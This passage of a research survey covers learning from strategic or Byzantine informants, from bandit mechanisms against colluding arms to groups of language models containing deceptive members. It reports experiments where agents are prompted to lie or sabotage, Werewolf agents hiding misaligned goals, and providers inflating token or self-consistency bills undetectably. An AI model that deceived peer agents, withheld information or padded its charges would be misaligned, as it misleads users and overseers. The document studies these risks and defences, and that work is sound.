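They can keep this up without talking or seeing one another's lunches, as long as they know her algorithm and see whom she picks. Each caterer works out how likely she is to choose it next, and serves a slightly better lunch when its chances are low. A low-regret algorithm responds to these small differences, so the business stays evenly divided. If one caterer still gets far ahead, the others serve their best lunches. The leader would then have to beat 0.7 to keep its customer, and would earn 0.2 a day instead of 0.3.

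Braverman and colleagues prove that K arms can sustain such an arrangement against any low-regret algorithm if the gap between the two best averages is at most 1/K of the best one. Here the gap is 0.2 and the limit is 0.3. The learner's total over T rounds is at most of order √(KTδ), where δ is her regret bound. If δ is of order √T, her total is at most about T^(3/4), so her average per round falls towards zero as T grows. With two arms, the arrangement works whatever the gap, because the better arm can take a larger share.

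This is an approximate equilibrium, in which no caterer can gain more than a vanishing amount per day by changing only its own behaviour. The theorem doesn't show that real caterers would find it. Nobody knows whether some low-regret algorithm also has an equilibrium that is good for the learner.

She could aim for a stricter standard, *policy regret*, which accounts for how the caterers would have responded to different choices. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2012 result that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. They conclude that she must use the caterers' self-interest, which a learner who treats them all as Byzantine can't do.

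How well the learner does also depends on what the arms want. According to a 2020 result by Feng, Parkes and Xu, ordinary bandit algorithms still achieve nearly the best arm's average when arms care only about how often the learner picks them. Such an arm has no reason to keep any of its reward from the learner.

### Charging the winner the runner-up's price

Braverman and colleagues' mechanism resembles a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

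1. The learner tries each caterer once, and treats the value of its lunch as its bid.
2. She tells the highest bidder the second-highest bid, here 0.7, and orders from it for nearly all the remaining days. If it ever delivers a different value, she drops it at once. If it complies throughout, it gets one more day on which it may keep everything.
3. She gives each of the other caterers one day on which it may keep everything.
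4. Finally, a caterer that bid w gets about u + ln w extra days on which it may keep everything. The constant u is 1 minus the logarithm of the lowest non-zero average.

The last step makes honest bids worthwhile even for caterers with no chance of winning. A caterer with average μ that bids w loses w on the first day and gains about μ·(u + ln w) at the end. Its net gain is greatest when w = μ, so it does best to bid its true average. In the example, u is about 1.9, and the three caterers get 1.8, 1.6 and 1.0 extra days on average.

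The best caterer gains nothing by bidding 0.8, because it would still win and owe 0.7. If the caterer worth 0.7 bid 0.95, it would win but owe 0.9 a day, so it would quit. Honest bidding is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Over 1,000 days, the learner gets about 693, close to the 700 she would get from the second-best caterer if it kept nothing.

Braverman and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee the learner the second-best average plus any fixed share of the gap above it. A caterer worth 0.9 can always imitate one worth 0.75. To discourage this, the learner must give less business to a winner who claims to be worth 0.75. But if the claim is true, she needs to give that caterer a lot of business to get her share of the gap. When the winner might have any of many different values, meeting all these requirements would take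 more days than there are.

A variant of the mechanism also works when some caterers always serve the best lunches they can, even if the learner doesn't know which ones. She then gets the best average among these honest caterers or the second-best among the strategic ones, whichever is higher. If the caterer worth 0.9 is honest, she gets about 0.9 a day.

The mechanism fails if a caterer's quality changes later, because she does all her learning at the start. The caterers also have to know their own averages, or she has to give them free trial days to find out. Bribes are possible even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The caterer worth 0.7 earns almost nothing by bidding honestly, so the best caterer could pay it to bid low. The price would then fall to 0.4, which would save the winner 0.3 a day.

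### When an arm can't pass on more than it earned

A caterer that delivers exactly 0.7 every day sometimes has to add its own money. This is impossible in other settings, such as when an online shop reports sales to an advertising platform and can hide a sale but can't invent one. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies arms that can never pass on more than they have just received. Under this restriction, a learner using Braverman and colleagues' approach loses an extra amount of order T^(2/3).

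Ben Yahmed and colleagues reduce this loss by changing the length of the trial phase. The learner tries all the remaining arms equally often and drops an arm once it is clearly worse than the leader. When only one is left, she keeps playing it unless its average falls clearly below the runner-up's. At the end she pays the winner the difference between what it passed on to her and the runner-up's average, and pays each loser a bonus that grows as its average approaches the winner's.

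In Braverman and colleagues' version for noisy rewards, every arm knows how long its trial will last, so the learner has to pay enough to offset all it could keep back in that time. Here, an arm that keeps back more looks worse and leaves the trial sooner. It has less to gain from cheating, so smaller bonuses are enough to make full honesty a dominant strategy. The learner's regret is then of order

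Σ (ln T)/(μ₁ − μₖ) + Σ (ln T)/(μ₂ − μₖ)

where μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … are the arms' true averages, the first sum runs over every arm except the best, and the second over every arm except the best two. In the worst case it is of order √(KT·ln T). The second sum arises because she needs to know the runner-up's average accurately to charge the winner the right price. In the catering example, the losers' bonuses come to about 1,550 over a million days.

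This regret is measured against μ₂, even though the winner honestly passes on μ₁, because the principal has to return the difference. The best caterer delivers lunches worth 0.9 a day and gets back 0.2 for each day at the end. This leaves the principal with 0.7 a day, the most she can count on under Braverman and colleagues' theorem.

### False descriptions, true results

A booking site recommends one restaurant to each user. The best choice varies from user to user, so the site relies on how restaurants describe themselves. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each restaurant sees its true features for that user, can report any features it likes, and wants as many recommendations as possible. The user's enjoyment is a weighted sum of the true features, plus noise.

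If the site recommends whichever restaurant sounds best, every restaurant will make itself sound as good as possible to every user. The site can then do no better than choose at random, even if it knows exactly what each feature is worth. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that standard algorithms, and one designed for corrupted features, also have regret proportional to T when the restaurants play an equilibrium.

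Their remedy is to compare each restaurant's claims with its results. If the site knows the weights, it adds up the enjoyment implied by a restaurant's descriptions and the enjoyment its users reported. It drops the restaurant permanently if the implied total exceeds the reported total by more than 2√(n·ln T), where n is the number of visits. With T = 10,000 rounds, a restaurant that exaggerates by 0.3 per visit can expect about 410 visits before the site drops it, and one that exaggerates by 0.1 can expect about 3,700. The probability that the site mistakenly drops an honest restaurant is at most 1/T².

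When the site doesn't know the weights, it can't reliably learn them, since it never sees the true features, but it doesn't need to. In a method called OptGTM, the site estimates a separate set of weights for each restaurant from that restaurant's own descriptions and results. If a restaurant always exaggerates every feature by a quarter, the weights estimated for it are a fifth too low, and the two errors cancel. Separate estimates also stop a group of restaurants from distorting how the site judges another one.

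With K restaurants, d features and T rounds, honesty is an approximate equilibrium in which a restaurant can gain at most order d√(KT) recommendations by lying, ignoring logarithms. If all restaurants are honest, the site's regret has the same order, compared with d√T when nobody has a reason to lie. In every exact equilibrium, regret is at most order d·K²·√(KT). With five restaurants, five features and 10,000 rounds, this last bound is about 28,000 even ignoring constants, which is more than the site could lose. Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that the K² factor is unnecessary.

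They tested the method at that size, with restaurants that adjusted their descriptions after each of 20 periods to gain more recommendations. LinUCB, a standard method that trusts descriptions, did better than OptGTM while the restaurants were honest, but by the end it did almost as badly as random choice. OptGTM's regret hardly changed. The restaurants still misdescribed themselves under OptGTM, but this affected the recommendations much less.

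### Judging each claim by everyone else's results

Separate estimates waste data, because each restaurant's results help the site judge only that restaurant. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) pools the data instead. To check a restaurant, the algorithm estimates the weights from all the other restaurants' descriptions and results. It then uses those weights to predict the restaurant's results from its own descriptions, and drops the restaurant if its actual results are clearly worse. When the restaurants are honest, regret is of order d√T, so the factor √K disappears. With N restaurants, regret in every equilibrium is at most of order d√T + √(NT).

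That second bound depends on strong assumptions. Verma and colleagues rule out collusion and assume that the site's optimistic estimates remain high enough even when restaurants exaggerate. They acknowledge that all the estimates become biased when several restaurants exaggerate at once.

Suppose all but one of the restaurants exaggerate every feature by a quarter. The pooled weights are then a fifth too low. An exaggerating restaurant truly worth 0.7 is still estimated at 0.7, so it passes the test. The honest restaurant is worth 0.8 but is estimated at 0.64, so it loses recommendations until it starts exaggerating too.

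In simulations, COBRA had lower regret than OptGTM, whether restaurants were honest or exaggerated by 10–20%. But the exaggerations were random, and the restaurants never adapted to the algorithm, so this was a weaker test of incentives than Kleine Buening and colleagues'.

*MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) criticises the assumptions behind both methods and describes an attack on a learner who wants to find the best option within a fixed number of trials. Standard methods choose which options to try based on their features. Suppose freshness and portion size each add 0.7 per unit to a dinner's value. The best restaurant honestly reports 0.45 of each, so it is worth 0.63. Two others have 0.3 of each and are worth 0.42, but one reports a full unit of freshness and no portion size, and the other reports the reverse.

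These two reports look ideal for learning what each feature is worth, so the method tries only those two restaurants. It concludes that each feature adds 0.42 per unit, which fits both results perfectly, predicts that the best restaurant is worth only 0.38, and never tries it. Li and Zhong prove that no test of the reported features alone can detect such distortions. Their method tries all the remaining options equally often, whatever their reported features, and drops those whose results don't match their descriptions. In equilibrium, its chance of a seriously wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of trials, apart from logarithmic factors.

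### Work that the customer can't see

All these tests rely on lies eventually showing up in the results, but AI providers can lie in ways that don't. Companies that sell access to language models often charge by the token, a short piece of text. Users see the text but not how the model divided it into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills the word "Damascus" as four tokens when the model produced two. The paper proposes charging by the character, which users can count.

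*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies a case that is harder to fix, in which a service has a model reason through a question several times, takes the most common answer, and charges for every attempt. Even if the provider commits to a stopping rule, it can run extra attempts and reorder them so that each one seems necessary. The reported sequence can have exactly the same statistical pattern as an honest one, so no audit of the reports can reliably detect the extra attempts.

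### Letting others explore

Agents who share a goal may still disagree about who should explore. If ten diners pool their results, each would rather eat at the current favourite while the others try unknown places. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, cite earlier work showing that people explore too little when they share everything, and that a free-rider's regret need not grow with time.

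A free-rider can do harm without lying, because the harm comes from the dinners he never tried. Every report he sends may be true, in which case a trimmed mean or a test of claims against results has no false report to catch. Barnea and colleagues assume that diners can verify one another's choices and results, as if each restaurant issued signed receipts, so a diner can withhold a result but can't fake one.

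Their mechanism, CAOS, rewards effort with information. Before each dinner, a diner leaves the group unless she expects to do better by staying than by eating alone. The plan tells those who stay where to eat, and afterwards they show one another where they went. Only diners who followed the plan exchange results, and they forward every new result to the rest of the group. If they exchanged results before showing where they went, a diner could eat at the favourite, collect everyone else's findings and then leave.

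Following CAOS is an equilibrium. If the plan sends everyone to the same restaurant each time, no diner has higher regret than she would if all of them cooperated. With UCB as the plan and m diners, each diner's regret is of order K·(ln T)/(mΔ), plus a term of order K.

A plan that assigns most of the exploration to one person can lose all its members. Suppose a diner exploring alone would have regret R, and a plan for ten diners gives one random member regret 2R and the others about 0.22R each. The average is only 0.4R, but the member with 2R leaves as soon as she learns her role. The role then passes to another member, who also leaves, and eventually everyone explores alone.

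### Arms that no incentive moves

Suppose the caterer worth 0.4 wants to ruin the newcomer's lunches and doesn't mind losing money. Under Braverman and colleagues' mechanism, it can bid 1, win, and then serve nothing. The newcomer drops it at once, but the mechanism doesn't replace it, so she gets almost nothing for the remaining days. An erratic caterer that wins honestly and then misses the exact price once does the same damage by accident. She could start again with the other two caterers, but the proof that honest bidding is best doesn't cover a mechanism that restarts.

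Debt-free reporting makes this sabotage harder. A caterer can't pass on more than it earns, so a poor one is unlikely to win. But if the best caterer is hostile, it can win honestly and then stop delivering. Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm also ends the game at that point.

An ordinary low-regret algorithm handles a saboteur easily, because a caterer that serves nothing is simply a bad arm. However, strategic caterers can exploit this kind of algorithm by colluding to share the business. The learner therefore has to judge whether sabotage or collusion is more likely. If the other caterers serve the best lunches they can, the ordinary algorithm is safer and gives her nearly the full value of the best caterer.

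On the booking site, the test of claims against results limits how much any restaurant can overpromise, whatever its motive. But the regret bounds also rely on good restaurants wanting to stay on the site. A hostile restaurant that is best for many users could exaggerate until the site drops it, and those users would have to go somewhere worse from then on. It could also describe itself as terrible. Both OptGTM and COBRA assume that no restaurant undersells itself, and neither can detect it. (Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which even a self-interested restaurant gains by doing so occasionally.)

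CAOS relies on diners wanting one another's results, but a saboteur may not care about those results. Barnea and colleagues have a stricter version that remains an equilibrium even after someone has broken the rules. In it, everyone stops sharing as soon as anyone reports a violation, so one saboteur can break up the whole group by eating at the wrong restaurant once. Each diner then has to explore all K restaurants alone.

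## Groups of language models with misleading members

The informants so far have sent numbers, names and labels, but a language model can also send an argument. If the newcomer asks seven models how to split a restaurant bill, each can show its working, and she can check the sums even if she doesn't know whether to trust the model. But a lying model can write an argument to persuade her of a wrong answer. Developers build groups of models in which each member answers a question, reads what the others wrote and revises its answer, so every member is both a learner and an informant.

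Language models in a group often make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two collections of questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection and 42% on the other. Both rates were at least about double the baseline. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

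Shared errors limit what a larger group can add. Suppose each of N agents is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them being right. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share that is right as

(p(1 − p)/N)·(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, this variance is about the same for 15 agents as for three independent ones, and even a thousand agents are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones.

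*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Honest models that share a mistake can therefore distort a vote as much as colluding ones, and a method that infers reliability from agreement would rate them as more reliable. Shared errors also affect how many votes a committee should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models to choose this number when wrongly accepting something and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful.

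### Seven agents, six of them "malicious"

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven language models can keep answering grade-school mathematics problems correctly even when up to six members are malicious. The study used ten such problems from the GSM8K dataset and ten questions from XSTest, a safety test that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. The agents exchanged answers with their neighbours in six kinds of network: chain, tree, star, layered, random and complete, in which every agent is connected to every other.

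The table gives the results with six malicious agents. "Before" and "after" are the percentages of agents that were right before and after the exchange, and "group" is the percentage of questions the group as a whole got right.

| Network | Maths: before | after | group | Safety: before | after | group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 62.9 | 68.6 | 70 | 22.9 | 45.7 | 20 |
| Tree | 67.1 | 75.7 | 70 | 32.9 | 44.3 | 30 |
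| Complete | 62.9 | 81.4 | 90 | 27.1 | 74.3 | 80 |
| Random | 70.0 | 74.3 | 80 | 30.0 | 51.4 | 30 |
| Layered | 68.6 | 71.4 | 70 | 32.9 | 62.9 | 90 |
| Star, malicious centre | 71.4 | 74.3 | 80 | 22.9 | 34.3 | 10 |
| Star, honest centre | 64.3 | 87.1 | 90 | 34.3 | 94.3 | 90 |

For comparison, the researchers ran groups of "traditional" agents, whose answers they supplied directly. These groups failed completely once more than two or three members were malicious.

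The paper's appendix shows that the "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, with the same "helpful assistant" prompt as the honest agent, a copy of the stronger GPT-4o-mini. They were not trying to mislead anyone, so in this report's terms they were faulty. Before the agents exchanged any messages, 62.9% of their answers to the mathematics questions were correct, which is between four and five of the seven agents on average. The six weaker agents must therefore have been right at least 57% of the time.

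The safety questions were a harder test, because only about two of the seven agents were right at the start. The complete network still reached the right answer on eight of the ten questions, and the chain did so on two. Models can apparently recognise a better answer from a minority if they receive it. But Zheng and colleagues chose the questions to separate the strong model from the weak one, and there were only ten, so one question changes a group's score by ten percentage points.

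### Why the one-third bound still stands

Zheng and colleagues say that their groups often tolerate more faulty members than the classical limit of one-third. Refuting that result about the Byzantine generals would require a method that survives every possible attack, but these groups were tested only with a weaker model that answered as well as it could.

The agents also had information that the generals lack. A lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from messages, but a model can solve the problem itself. GPT-4o-mini could have ignored all six neighbours and been as accurate as it was alone, so that accuracy is the baseline the group has to exceed. Also, with six malicious agents out of seven, there is only one honest agent, so no two honest agents can disagree.

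### When nobody can check the answer

Agents lose this protection when the answer depends on facts that only other agents have seen. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents different parts of a story in which people move an object. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. No agent sees every move or knows where its part fits in the sequence, but together they have enough evidence to work out where the turnip ends up. They share what they saw, discuss it for three rounds and vote.

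The researchers ran 120 stories with groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5. In the deceptive version of each story, they instructed one of the two agents that had seen the last move to give a false account. A majority of the other agents found the right location in 72.5% of the honest runs and 14.2% of the deceptive ones. In about half of the deceptive runs that failed, the majority chose the false location, and the rest ended without a conclusion. Grok 4.5 did best in the honest runs and worst in the deceptive ones.

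The other witness to the last move told the truth throughout, but 70.7% of the remaining agents' statements endorsed the liar's account and only 25.4% endorsed the honest witness's. The lie also misled the group when the liar was absent from the discussion. In a test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The other four agents found the right place in 77.5% of runs when the witness had said nothing, and in 30.8% when it had given its false account before leaving.

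The agents could not have caught every lie, however well they reasoned. Suppose the liar claims that someone moved the turnip once more, from the pantry back to the bottle. None of the others knows which move was the last, so this need not contradict anything they saw. An honest witness to a real fourth move would have sent the same message. The best verdict is then "unknown", and lies of this kind were in fact the most damaging. When Yan and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own, the observers reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. But they found the truth in only 32 runs, compared with 31. The observers were more cautious, which was often the right response, but caution could not supply the missing evidence. (The models used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so a more careful group might have done better on the lies that it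 could detect.)

### Failing to agree on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents try to agree on a number when no agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number to all the others with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

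The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small models. In 600 runs with no Byzantine agents, they succeeded 41.6% of the time, with a success rate of 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the agents that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. When there are no Byzantine agents, a few lines of code could solve the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

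Berdoz and colleagues then put eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B together with one to four Byzantine agents, whose prompts told them to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They report that success collapsed with even one Byzantine agent. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

The one-third bound doesn't explain these failures, because a Byzantine agent had to send the same message to everyone. The honest agents could always have agreed by applying one fixed rule to the proposals they all saw, though the rule might have picked a Byzantine agent's number. The design of the game probably contributed to the delays. With four Byzantine agents out of 12, stopping took eight votes, so a single hesitant honest agent could keep the game going. The honest agents also had inconsistent instructions, since one part of their prompt required all agents to propose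 the same value and another required only the honest ones to.

Giving the agents a fixed rule does help. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and found that they could fail to agree even when theory guarantees that agreement is possible. A classical filter that discards extreme proposals, much like a trimmed mean, raised their success rate to about 100%. But the Byzantine agents pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter, so the test used the kind of attack that the filter handles best.

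### Whose confidence to use

A group could give more weight to answers that are more likely to be right. Reliability can be estimated from an informant's record, as in an earlier section, but a language model can also state how confident it is in each answer. In Zheng and colleagues' second method, each agent gives its answer a confidence between 0 and 1. Agents adopt the answer of any neighbour more confident than themselves, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

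A liar can exploit this by claiming to be certain. Suppose six agents answer 35 with a confidence of 0.9, and a seventh answers 40 with a confidence of 1. Under the last step alone, 40 wins by 1 to 0.9, although six of the seven agents disagree. The first step makes this worse, because the six would already have switched to 40. Relying on stated confidence can also fail when no agent lies. On the ten safety questions, groups with six weak agents were right only 20% to 40% of the time using this method.

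Zheng and colleagues also tried reading confidence from a model's internal activity, using a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Groups with six weak agents out of seven then got every question right in every network. At the end, seven agents were correct in a complete network, three in a chain, and two in a star with the strong agent at its edge. We would expect these numbers if only the strong agent had been right at first and its direct neighbours had copied it. The method requires access to every agent's internal activity, and whoever controls a hostile agent could supply false readings.

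Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have the receiver compute the confidence instead. In their method, *Self-Anchored Consensus*, every agent takes these steps:

1. It answers the question, then checks its own answer and scores it between 0 and 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and scores each of theirs in the same way, ignoring any confidence they claim.
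3. Of the neighbours that scored lower than its own answer, it discards the F with the lowest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It writes a new answer after rereading its own and those it kept, with their scores, and then returns to step 2.

Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. It discards the three lowest-scoring answers and keeps the one it scored 0.7, which may still contain something useful. With seven agents and six rounds, the method takes 91 calls to a model, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

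The theory assumes that no reliable agent has more than F bad neighbours. It also requires the network to be *(F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. A ring fails this test even for F = 1. If we cut it into two halves of at least two agents each, no agent has more than one neighbour in the other half, so the ring could split in two if each agent discards one neighbour. In a robust network, at least one agent's answers can still reach everyone, directly or through others, after the discarding. A reliable agent also gives every answer it keeps a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. This guarantee covers only scores, so a wrong answer that convinces the receiver will still pass the filter.

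Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches in groups of seven agents. In most tests, four agents used a strong model, two used a weaker one, and one was an adversary that sent poor answers with a claimed confidence of 1. The table shows results for complete networks. The first column of figures gives the strong agents' average accuracy before the exchange, in the runs that used the receiver's scores. The other columns show how often a majority of the honest agents was right at the end.

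| Test and strong model | Strong agents at first (%) | Self-reported confidence (%) | Receiver's scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH), GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 49.0 | 78.0 |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 83 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68 | 47.2 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 maths, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74 | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| HMMT-25 maths, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 10.0 | 93.3 |

The receiver's own scores prevented the collapse in every test. The gain over a strong agent working alone was much smaller, and sometimes negative. In the last test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries, and the four copies' accuracy fell from 100% before they talked to 93% afterwards.

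Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which replayed a weak model's answers and didn't try to argue convincingly for a false one. They note that the method depends on how well agents can judge answers, and that an overconfident agent may reject its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one. The method would also help little in the turnip example, because an agent that didn't see the last move can judge only whether a story sounds plausible.

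### When only part of the group must act

Many joint tasks don't need everyone. Suppose five friends want to move a piano, which takes three people. If three or more lift, it moves, and if nobody lifts, no harm is done, but if only one or two lift, they get hurt. Mao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IBGP*, call this the *imperfect Byzantine generals problem*. There are n honest agents and t attackers, and each honest agent starts out either ready or not ready to act. A solution has to meet two conditions, whatever the attackers say:

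- Either at least k of the ready honest agents act, or none does.
- If all n honest agents are ready, at least k of them act.

A single round of messages isn't enough. Suppose three of the five friends are ready, there is one attacker, and a friend lifts if she counts at least four people ready, including herself. The attacker tells two of the three that he is ready and says nothing to the third. Those two count four and lift, while the third counts three and doesn't. If the threshold were five, the same attack would work when four friends were ready.

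Mao and colleagues use several rounds and keep the number of rounds secret until the last one arrives. In each ordinary round, a ready agent stays in only if it counts at least k + t ready agents. In the last round, an agent that is still in acts if it counts at least k. If the attacker uses his trick in an ordinary round, two friends stay in. If another ordinary round follows, they count at most three ready agents, including the attacker, so both drop out and nobody lifts. They get hurt only if the next round is the last, because then three is enough. The attacker can try this only once and has to guess when. His probability of success is at most that of the most likely number of rounds, which is 5% if every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely.

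The method can tolerate a share of attackers close to one half, compared with one third for full agreement. When all n honest agents are ready, they stay in only if n is at least k + t, where k is the number of agents the task needs and t is the number of attackers. The attackers' share of the whole group must therefore be below one half, and it can get close to one half only when k is small compared with t. If moving the piano takes three people and there are three attackers, the group needs six honest friends, and the limit is again one third. The method also needs a source of random numbers that all the agents share and the attackers can't predict.

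Mao and colleagues tested the method on agents trained by trial and error, not on language models. In seven of eight simulated tasks, including group hunting and StarCraft II, the agents kept at least 96% of their usual performance when attackers corrupted their messages. In the eighth, they kept about half. Mao and colleagues suggest that language models could follow the protocol from simple instructions in a prompt. But any model that misunderstands the instructions counts as an attacker, and judging by the number-picking game, many models could misunderstand them.

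### Agents told to lie and agents with another goal

In most of these experiments, agents misled others because they were told to deceive or disrupt, or because they were weak models. Very few experiments give an agent another goal and leave it to decide whether to mislead. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its agents played Werewolf, a game in which six villagers try to identify and vote out two hidden werewolves, who eliminate a player each night. One villager, the Seer, can learn another player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player from the werewolves.

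The researchers varied one player's goal and kept its role the same. The goal was for the player's own team to win, as usual, for the other team to win, or only for the player to stay alive. They ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model, using Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5 mini.

When every player had the usual goal, the villagers won about 71% of games. When one villager cared only about staying alive, their win rate fell by 13.75 percentage points on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only a few combinations of model and role. A villager who wanted the werewolves to win did more harm, lowering the win rate by up to 57 points when that player was the Seer. This second goal is close to an order to sabotage the team, so the self-preserving player is the better test of an agent that merely wants something else. But even that player's goal came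 from a prompt, in a game where every player expects deception, so the results may not carry over to a model that acquired a different goal in training.

The self-preserving players harmed their team mostly through their actions and the information they withheld. The Doctor used between 24% and 70% of its protections on itself, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 15% normally. The Seer revealed its role in 20% of its statements, down from 36%. These players did not survive significantly more often.

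The other players didn't notice the misaligned player, and they mostly failed to identify it even when Fauchard and colleagues asked them from time to time whether anyone might be pursuing a different goal. The misaligned players' private reasoning differed clearly according to their goal, but their public statements looked much the same whatever the goal. Filtering messages by the receiver's own confidence would not help with a Seer that keeps quiet, because the other players never receive the report they need.
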